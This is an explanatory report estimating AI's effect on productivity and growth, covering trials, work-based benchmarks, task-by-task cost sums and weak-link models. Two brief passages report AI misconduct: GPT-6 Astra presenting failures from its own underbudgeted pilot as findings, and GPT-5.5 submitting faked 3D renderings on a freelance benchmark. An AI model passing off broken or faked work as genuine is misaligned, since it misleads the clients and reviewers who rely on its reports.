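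A survey avoids these problems but relies again on self-reports, which are unreliable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI were 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without it, depending on how the question was worded.

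AI can raise the speed of work more than its value, because people change which tasks they do. An analyst might need ten hours to write a report without AI. With AI, the report takes eight hours, and the analyst uses the other two to build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Doing both without AI would have taken 30 hours, so the analyst worked three times as fast. But the analyst would never have spent 20 hours on the dashboard, and if nobody needs it much, AI has added little more than the value of the two hours saved on the report. GDP is closer to this measure of value than to the speed-up, because buyers pay for results they want.

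METR has reasons to doubt even the value figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and judged both claims exaggerated.

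Cunningham and colleagues use reports of this kind to make a rough estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been associated with about 9% higher productivity in AI research since coding agents appeared. If the reported gains are exaggerated, the 9% figure is too high.

METR's newest design, like Merali's, gives everyone AI and varies the model. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

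That is far more than 8% a year. The task especially suits AI, since a program can measure a script's running time after every change, and an agent can keep trying while its user does something else. The pilot also measures only human time, so it leaves out the cost of the model's work. But everyone did the same task and nobody had to give up AI, so the pilot avoids the selection effects that made the second developer trial unreliable.

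### Tests built from paid work

Another approach is to give models work that someone has paid for and check whether the result is good enough. OpenAI's GDPval is the broadest collection of such tasks. Its headline measure is the share of tasks on which expert graders prefer the model's work to a professional's, often with ties included. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

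The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete freelance projects. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work and $140,000 in value. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. The score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human reviewers think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

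The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, from July 2026. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The highest score rose sixfold in about nine months, but the best agent still failed on more than four in five projects.

Better models account for only part of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, describes a second agent, added in the new tests, that checked each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. If it had spent its full budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the roughly $600 that the average project in the index is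 worth.

The same report notes that human working time predicts which tasks are hard for AI in programming, but not which of these projects are. This weakens any conversion from the time horizon to a share of freelance work. Over nine months, the automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, so the share of projects that still needed a human fell from 97.5% to 84.2%. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have doubled about twice in that time. The implied exponent k, which sets how fast the human-only share falls as the horizon grows, is about 0.1, while estimates from task lengths run from 0.34 to 1.87. The human-only share therefore fell much more slowly over this period than the conversion predicts, although the index counts projects rather than hours, and progress may be slow only at the start.

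Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard for employees. In the October 2026 round, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave the top score to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models under study.

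The newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong found that they too fall short of the employee standard. A model can therefore lead the index and still produce work that an employer would have to correct.

### From a good score to a finished job

A model that meets 65% of the requirements has not done 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and an employer would still have to send the work back. Hong and colleagues argue that this could explain why the economic effect lags behind the scores. A rise from 65% to 80% doesn't help a firm that wants to hand over a task completely, but the last few points can make that possible. Epoch AI dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step.

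Win rates on separate tasks have a similar weakness when the tasks form a sequence. If a job has ten steps and AI completes each one acceptably 90% of the time, all ten succeed only 35% of the time, assuming failures are independent and nobody corrects them.

Firms usually do have someone to correct them, and the gain then depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose a worker lets AI try first, checks the result and redoes the task from scratch if it is bad. Let p be the chance that the result is acceptable, and r the time for checking as a fraction of the time for doing the task by hand. Compared with working alone, output per hour is

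1 / (1 + r − p)

The worker gains only if p, the model's success rate, is larger than r, the time spent checking its work as a share of the time needed to do the task by hand. If checking takes a tenth of that time, the 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index raises output per hour by about 6%. Going from 20% to 30% success raises it by 12.5%, and going from 80% to 90% raises it by 50%. The same improvement in success rate therefore raises output more when the model is already better, which is one reason to expect the elasticity to rise over time.

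Checking can be slow and hard to automate. In one 3D modelling project, according to 新智元, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings that a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its geometry. The Center for AI Safety also tried AI reviewers, which overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

### How adoption multiplies or mutes the gain

All of these trials and tests start with someone using AI. In the economy, the gain also depends on how many people use it and for how much of their work:

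share of working time saved = a × i × s

Here a is the share of workers who use AI, i is the share of their work they use it for, and s is the fraction of time it saves on that work. If half of all workers use AI for 10% of their work and save 30% of the time on it, the total saving is 1.5% of all work time. A new model that cuts the time for assisted tasks by another 8% raises s to about 36% and the total to 1.8%. If workers also use AI for twice as much of their work, the total rises to 3.6%.

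Because the three factors multiply, their elasticities with respect to capability add. Merali's trials measure only the response of s, since everyone in the treatment groups had a model and a suitable task. They leave out any additional use a better model may bring, which could be the larger effect.

Among software developers, adoption (*a*) has little room left to grow, but intensity of use seems to have more. In a survey of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies by the analytics firm DX, 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month. In its February update, METR put the share of commits (saved code changes) on GitHub written by Anthropic's Claude Code at about 4%. This figure excludes other tools and code that people accept from an assistant and submit themselves, but it shows that developers can use AI every month without handing over much of their work.

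Use can also intensify quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite Favaro and Clark (2026), who report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, for the same reason as the analyst's dashboard.

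Most firms are far from this. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found workplace adoption of AI to be well short of the industry's claims. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues still expect AI to raise their firm's productivity, by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

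The table turns three of these results into elasticities. Each row divides a yearly rise in productivity by the time horizon's 193 log points.

| Evidence | Rise in productivity, log points per year | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of the value of their work (from 1.3 to 2 times the no-AI level, March 2025 to March 2026) | 43 | 0.2 |
| Merali's trial with consultants, analysts and managers | 8 | 0.04 |
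| Executives' expectations for their firms | 0.5 | 0.002 |

The first figure is probably too high, since it comes from self-reports by keen users. The last is a forecast for whole firms, including work done without AI. Adoption alone could explain the gap between the trial and the forecast. If Merali's 8% a year holds for AI-assisted tasks, and workers spend about 6% of their time on them, a firm's productivity rises by about 0.5% a year, which is what the executives expect.

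But they expect output to rise by only 0.8% over the three years, which implies that their firms will employ slightly fewer people. GDP would gain the full 1.4% only if the people these firms would otherwise have employed produced as much somewhere else.

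## Adding up cost savings task by task

Economists estimating AI's effect on the whole economy usually start from tasks instead of firms. They estimate how much AI cuts the cost of each task, weight the saving by the task's share of the economy, and add up the results. The method relies on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten.

### Hulten's theorem

According to Hulten's theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of an economy's costs, and better software lets firms do the same bookkeeping with 10% fewer resources. This frees 0.2% of the economy's people and equipment. If they are as productive in their new uses as they were before, total output rises by 0.2%. With several activities, the gains add up:

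TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (share of the economy × cost saving)

The formula depends on two conditions that matter for AI. Prices must reflect costs, because otherwise a task's share of spending does not measure what its resources could produce elsewhere. The saving must also be small, because the formula uses each task's share from before the change, and that share may change if the task becomes much cheaper.

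Adding up the cost savings from each task gives a one-time rise in the level of productivity. Economists turn this into a growth rate by assuming the rise is spread over a set period, usually ten years. Once every firm has adopted the technology, the extra growth stops, unless AI has improved in the meantime or has sped up the discovery of new ideas.

### Acemoglu's four factors

The best-known estimate of this kind is also one of the lowest. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied four numbers:

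TFP gain over ten years = share of work exposed × share of that work profitable to automate × labour cost saved × labour's share of cost

The exposed share, 19.9% of GDP, comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues. They rated whether a language model, with extra software built around it if necessary, could at least halve the time a task takes.

AI that can do a task may still cost more than a worker. Acemoglu estimated the share of exposed work that would be profitable to automate from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. They estimated that American firms would save money by automating only 23% of vision tasks at current costs. Multiplying the exposed share by 23% leaves 4.6% of the economy's work.

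The labour saving of 27% is the average from two early studies of AI assistance. One found a 40% gain on professional tasks, and the other found a 14% gain among customer service agents. The last factor, 0.57, is labour's share of costs in the exposed tasks. It is included because AI saves working time but not the cost of buildings and equipment.

The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, or about 0.7% over ten years and 0.07 percentage points a year. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year grows by 2.07% instead. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn, while much of the remaining work depends on context and has no clear measure of success. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%.

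### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula and his labour share but changed the other three factors. Their result is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

Aghion and Bunel raised the exposed share to 60%, using a study that rated the abilities each job requires rather than rating its tasks separately. That study gives a share of work, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. They raised the profitable share to 50% because computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and Svanberg and colleagues projected a share near 50% after ten years at that rate. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. Their estimate of a 40% saving includes a third study, of programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was so narrow.

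On a logarithmic scale, the exposed share accounts for about half of the gap between the two estimates, the profitable share for a third and the labour saving for the rest. Most of the gap therefore comes from choices about how to measure exposure and which studies to count. Only the profitable share involves a forecast of how the technology's cost will change. Using the lowest and highest values they found for each factor, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

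Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate is higher still. According to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the bank's economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani expected generative AI to be able to do up to a quarter of current work. They forecast that it would raise labour productivity by about 15%, or 1.5 percentage points a year, over the ten years after widespread adoption. A 15% gain from a quarter of all work implies an average labour saving of about 60% on that work.

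Goldman Sachs's figure of 1.5 points is for output per worker, which rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more when productivity goes up. A common approximation for the TFP gain is the gain in output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. Using Acemoglu's labour share of 0.57, Goldman Sachs's figure is equivalent to a TFP gain of about 0.9 points, and Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.07 points is equivalent to a gain of 0.12 points in output per worker.

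The highest of these estimates uses records of actual AI use. In November 2025 Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes and that AI cut the time by about 80%. The company weighted these savings by working time and wages, and assumed no savings on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. Spread over ten years, the savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points a year to TFP growth.

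Anthropic expresses each saving as a logarithm. An 80% saving is a fivefold speed-up, or 161 log points, so a total of 18 log points over the decade implies that the affected tasks make up about 11% of the wage bill. The table compares the four estimates, and "implied" marks the figures derived here by working backwards.

| Estimate | Share of work affected | Labour saved on that work | Labour's share | TFP growth, points a year |
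|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Goldman Sachs | 25% | 60% (implied) | 0.57 (Acemoglu's value) | 0.9 (implied) |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 11% (implied) | 80% | about 0.6 | 1.1 |

Anthropic's affected share is well below Aghion and Bunel's, so its high total depends on the 80% saving, which is probably too large. The figure leaves out time people spend outside the conversation, such as checking and correcting the result. Randomised trials have found savings of 14% to 56%, and sometimes losses. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well, but the calculation applies the saving to every instance of a task in the economy.

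In January 2026 Anthropic lowered its estimate of the gain in labour productivity from 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2 by accounting for the tasks Claude fails. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks under an hour and 45% of tasks over five hours when requests came through its programming interface.

Estimates that model industries as well as tasks fall in the same range. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, simplify an OECD study to a single multiplication: 30% of tasks exposed to AI, 20% of those profitably automated and a 30% cost saving, which gives 0.18 points of TFP growth a year. The study's own estimates were higher, at 0.25 to 0.6 points, partly because cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in others. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci,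 Gal and Schief, 2026), by the same three economists as the OECD study, projects gains for 65 American industries and raises the top of the range to 0.9 points.

### Letting capability rise

All of these estimates cover a decade, but most hold AI's capability fixed at one date. Acemoglu bases his share of exposed tasks on language models of about GPT-4's level, and takes his estimate of labour savings from trials with models at least as old. Anthropic assumes that in ten years people will still be using the AI of late 2025, with the same skill, and warns that its figure is therefore not a prediction.

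The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) lets the inputs rise, though slowly. According to Cunningham's summary, the labour saving grows from 25% to 40% over several decades, and the affected share of GDP grows from about 10% to perhaps 15% within two decades. The paper projects that generative AI will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. In Merali's trial with office professionals, by contrast, each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. At that rate, a saving of 25% would grow to 40% in less than three years.

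We can recompute Acemoglu's sum with faster AI improvement. We assume that his inputs describe the start of the decade and that the time needed for AI-assisted tasks then falls by 8% a year, Merali's figure. For the share of tasks affected, we use Barak's slow case, in which AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. We also assume that by the tenth year firms use AI wherever it is profitable, and that newly affected tasks get the same saving as those already affected.

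| What improves over the decade | Share of work affected in year ten | Labour saved on that work | TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Labour saving only | 4.6% | 68% | 0.18 |
| Affected share only | 63% | 27% | 0.97 |
| Both | 63% | 68% | 2.4 |

With both inputs rising, the same formula gives a result 35 times as large. The affected share matters more than the saving because it starts so low. These assumptions are generous for the whole economy because reaching 63% would require AI to do some work that even Aghion and Bunel do not count as exposed, including physical work. Adoption could also lag. Penn Wharton assumes that 40% to 50% of workers will use AI by the end of its first decade, and the midpoint of that range would reduce the 2.4 points to 1.1.

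### Where the small-change assumption fails

Hulten's theorem also stops being reliable in the last row of the table. Take a task that accounts for 10% of all costs. If AI makes it 5% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.5%, however buyers respond. But if AI makes it 80% cheaper, the gain depends heavily on their response. If buyers want no more of the task than before, total costs fall by 8% and productivity rises by 8.7%. If they buy five times as much, so that the task keeps its 10% share of spending, productivity rises by 17.5%.

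For Acemoglu's original inputs, these two cases give ten-year gains of 0.7% and 0.8%, so the approximation introduces little error. When both inputs improve, the two cases give 32% and 51%, or 2.8% and 4.2% a year. The formula gives 2.4 points a year, which is lower than both.

By using logarithms, Anthropic in effect assumes that every task keeps its share of spending. If people instead wanted only as much of each task as before, the same 80% saving on 11% of the wage bill would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, rather than 1.8. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how far plentiful AI output can substitute for the work AI cannot do. We cannot determine this by adding up savings, because that method holds the shares fixed.

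### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Published forecasts differ by far more than these sums do. Cunningham compared 14 of them and found that most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while many people inside the AI industry expect 3 to 30. The highest published figures come from models in which AI eventually does nearly all work. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth rises to about 18% a year, and Epoch AI's GATE model gives 30% under its default settings. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect 30% annual growth in the United States over the next decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) covers a similar range and puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at almost a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

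Cunningham argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists and AI researchers would forecast similar growth if they expected the same capabilities, but many economists assume AI will stay close to its present level. The recomputed sum partly supports this, since rising capability alone moved Acemoglu's result from the bottom of the economists' range to above the top. But the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's has little to do with future capability.

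A survey can test the claim directly by asking people to forecast growth assuming a given level of AI capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

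The median economist forecast annual GDP growth of 2.0% for 2025 to 2029 in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. For the late 2040s, the rapid-scenario forecast was only slightly higher, at 3.5%. AI experts forecast 3.7% and 5.3% for the same two periods in the rapid scenario. Most respondents predicted growth well below the 10% to 30% in the boldest forecasts, even when told to assume AI far more capable than today's.

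Karger and colleagues then split the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from economists' different growth forecasts within the same scenario, and only 0.3% from their different views about which scenario would occur. Contrary to Cunningham, they conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

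A rough calculation shows why the second number is so small. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median economist expects the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. The middle half of the growth forecasts for the rapid scenario runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

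In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Consistent with this, they expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 in the rapid scenario and 8% in the slow one. The extra 1.3 points of growth would make output about 6.5% larger after five years. If that gain came from the additional 16% of hours, output would rise by roughly 40% for each assisted hour, before allowing for the smaller labour force they also expected. Their forecasts thus resemble a task-by-task calculation with a large saving per task and a low rate of use.

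The survey is weaker evidence about the dispute between economists and AI insiders. Its AI experts thought rapid progress no more likely than the economists did (the middle half gave it a probability of 5% to 20%), so the sample probably lacked the people with the boldest views. Each scenario also combined cognitive work with robotics, and respondents who departed from the description usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be about capability. Karger and colleagues add that the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled the forecasts towards them.

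The probabilities are also becoming outdated. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, but current models have already passed that scenario's mark for day-long programming jobs on METR's software tasks. Real freelance jobs are messier than those tasks, though. Revised expectations about AI also need not change the growth forecasts much. Karger and colleagues found that a separate expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario higher odds but made similar economic forecasts.

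Cunningham's claim holds for people who already believe that highly capable AI would transform growth. If someone expects 20% growth in the rapid scenario, raising that scenario's probability from 6.7% to 20% adds more than two percentage points to their overall growth forecast, compared with 0.13 points for the median economist.

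## Why work that AI cannot do limits output

Most production combines many tasks, so the gain in output from a saving on one task depends on the others. A builder with a thousand free house designs but no electrician cannot finish a house. Adding up cost savings misses this because it assumes that a saving on one task raises output by the same amount whatever happens to the others. Economists who accept that AI will become very capable but still expect modest growth usually base their case on the dependence between tasks. They describe it with a production function, a formula that calculates total output from the amount of each task done.

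### How tasks combine

For a large number of equally important tasks, the usual formula is

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, so output is one divided by the average of the reciprocals.

Suppose there are two tasks, and one unit of each gives an output of 1. Raising the first task to 10 units brings the average of the reciprocals to 0.55 and output to 1.8. Raising it to 1,000 units brings output to just under 2, and no further increase can take it past 2, because there is still only one unit of the second task. Output has a limit of this kind whenever σ is below 1, but at σ = 1 or above it grows without limit as the amount of one task increases.

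Economists call the tasks that hold output back weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. The model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Computing is the usual modern example. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert even if the computer can invert it almost instantly.

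Weak links also become more valuable as the other tasks get cheaper. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster scan reading raises the value of the rest.

### What free software would add

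Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider an extreme case in which AI makes software free and unlimited. If s is the share of GDP that pays for the tasks that become free, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If software became free, the economy would be about 2% richer at σ = 0.5, where the outer exponent is one. The gain would be 0.9% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and 6% at σ = 0.75. It would come only once, because the price of software cannot fall below zero.

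Larger shares give larger gains, but the gains are still modest if σ is low. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of labour's share pays for cognitive work. Making all cognitive work free and unlimited would raise output by about 19% at σ = 0.3. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's essay has a similar example in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP also rises by 19%. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2.

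All of these examples hold the amount of every other task fixed. They include the free software but not the other work programmers could do once they no longer need to write it. That may be realistic over a few months, but over decades people change occupations and new workers train for the jobs that remain.

### The ceiling on output

To include this movement, take an economy that uses only labour, with L workers spread evenly over equally important tasks. In suitable units, output is L. AI then takes over all tasks except a human-only share S, and supplies them in unlimited quantity. The automated tasks no longer hold anything back, which raises output by a factor of S^(−σ/(1−σ)), as in the software example. All L workers can also crowd into the remaining tasks, so each of these gets 1/S times as much labour as before. Multiplying the two factors gives

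ceiling on output = L × S^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli derives this ceiling for AI research and proves that no division of people and computing power between tasks can exceed it. The same mathematics applies to an economy that produces goods. The table shows how much the movement of workers matters. The last two columns use Jones's example, in which AI replaces half of all inputs.

| σ | Gain from free software | Gain from replacing half of inputs, if the freed inputs stay idle | The same, if they move to the remaining tasks |
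|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 19% | 138% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 35% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% | 300% |
| 0.61 | 3.2% | 196% | 491% |

Jones's 19% gain rises to 138% if everyone whose work AI takes over becomes equally productive at something else. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, and some people will never switch occupations. The true gain therefore lies between the two columns and moves towards the higher one over time.

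The gain also depends on σ, which nobody has measured for AI across a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace labour in general, and also cite the falling share of income that goes to computing. A review of that literature found a mean of 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits because firms hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), and allows a range from 0 to 0.83.

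At σ = 0.61, the exponent in the formula for the ceiling is 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If the human-only share falls by 1% a year, the ceiling rises by about 2.6% a year, slightly faster than American output per person has grown. If the share is divided by 1.1 each year, as in Barak's slow case, the ceiling rises by about 28% a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. Human-only tasks severely limit output at any moment, but the ceiling rises quickly if AI keeps taking over those tasks.

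### What the time-horizon trend implies

METR's time horizon, a measure of AI capability, has grown by 193 log points a year since 2023. Combined with Tadepalli's exponent of 1.31 for how work hours decline with task length, this trend implies that the human-only share falls by 253 log points, or 92%, a year. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling on output then rises about 650-fold each year.

No economy is doing this, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong. Lowering σ does not solve the problem. Even at σ = 0, where tasks cannot replace each other at all, the ceiling would rise 12-fold a year only because everyone moves to the shrinking set of remaining tasks. The table repeats the calculation with slower falls in the human-only share. The last row uses the rate at which Jones and Tonetti estimate American firms have automated tasks since 1950.

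| Basis for the human-only share | Fall per year | Yearly growth factor of the ceiling, σ = 0.3 | The same, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks over four hours | 92% | 37 | 650 |
| GDPval tasks | 48% | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 to July 2026 | 18% | 1.32 | 1.65 |
| Barak's slow case | 9% | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| American business, 1950 to 2023 | 1.7% | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The most doubtful assumption is that 15 long software tasks represent the whole economy. Replacing them with GDPval's broader set of tasks lowers the estimate from 650 to 5.4. That is still far above any growth rate on record, so the other assumptions must be wrong too. The calculation also assumes that firms hand over work to AI on the day it becomes able to do it, and that displaced workers start new jobs at once with no loss of productivity.

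It also assumes unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli shows that output in this kind of model cannot exceed the combined labour of people and AI. Reaching the ceiling would therefore require AI to do the work of about 650 present-day workforces after one year, and more than 400,000 after two. Computing capacity grows far more slowly than that.

A further assumption is that the human-only share keeps falling by the same percentage every year. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which firms' own data improve machines on automated tasks and allow more tasks to be automated. If every task eventually becomes automatable, the share left to people falls as a power of time, so the percentage fall shrinks every year. If the share were inversely proportional to the years elapsed, the ceiling at σ = 0.61 would rise by about 26% a year after ten years and 5% a year after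 fifty. Growth still becomes explosive in this model once the economy also accumulates capital.

This discredits predicting GDP directly from the time-horizon trend, but not the trend itself. The bottom row of the table shows the ceiling rising by about 2.5% a year at σ = 0.3, which suggests that the ceiling describes the past reasonably well.

### AI must take over more tasks and get better at them

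The ceiling assumes that AI does its own tasks in unlimited quantity. The economist Benjamin Jones (no coauthor of the paper with Tonetti) stresses that AI's effect depends on two things, the share of tasks it takes over and its productivity on those tasks, and that both must rise to produce rapid growth. Tadepalli proves a version of this for AI research. If effective AI labour X is the number of human workers whose work AI could do, and α is the share of tasks AI can do, output is

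Y = (α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is no larger than X/(L + X). Beyond that point there is too little AI labour for all the tasks it could do, people go back to some of them, and output is simply L + X.

Suppose σ is 0.61, AI can do half of all tasks, and it supplies as much labour as the human workforce. Output is then twice its level without AI. If AI becomes ten times as productive at the same tasks, output rises to 4.3 times the level without AI. If it becomes a hundred times as productive, output reaches 5.5 times that level. Further improvement at those tasks adds little, because output cannot exceed 5.9 times the level without AI.

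If AI's productivity stays where it started and the share of tasks it can do rises from 50% to 90%, output does not change, because the amount of AI labour is the same and people and AI were already spread evenly over the tasks. But if AI can do 90% of tasks and is also ten times as productive, output reaches 11 times its original level. At a hundred times the productivity, it reaches 68 times. A longer time horizon mainly raises the share of tasks AI can do, while cheaper and faster models raise its productivity, so neither trend alone is enough to forecast output.

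According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that automating new tasks raises capital's share of income, while improving the machines that do already automated tasks lowers it. Because these effects can offset each other, steady growth with a stable division of income between capital and labour is possible even while automation continues, which is roughly what the United States has experienced.

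### How much automation added to past growth

Charles Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link model to American history. In their model a firm can give any task to people or to machines, and it chooses whichever is cheaper. When machines improve enough relative to their cost, the task passes to them. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch by itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the task now improves at the pace of machines. This leads to a breakdown of TFP growth:

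TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at tasks, plus growth from other sources such as higher-quality products.

Official statistics provide every number this calculation needs except the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimated that pace using ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated, roughly decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. Averaged over all tasks, the automated share of American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so the share left to people fell by 1.7% a year. In software and computer manufacturing, the share left to people fell faster, by 3% to 4% a year.

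The calculation also needs an assumption about which tasks firms automate. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks have above-average labour costs. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are hard for people, such as solving complex equations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

At σ = 0.3, a 1.7% yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people raises labour's effective productivity by 2.4% a year, because each worker's effort goes to fewer tasks. In the national accounts, that productivity grew by 2.3% a year. People's productivity at a given task must therefore have fallen by at least 0.1% a year, so almost all TFP growth must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. With capital's share at 0.35, these rates give the recorded TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

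Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the old ones. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost nothing, compared with the actual 42%, and growth would have slowed to the rate at which people improve. In the industries where they stop automation in 1987, the loss of TFP growth ranges from 20% in computer manufacturing to 57% in motor vehicles.

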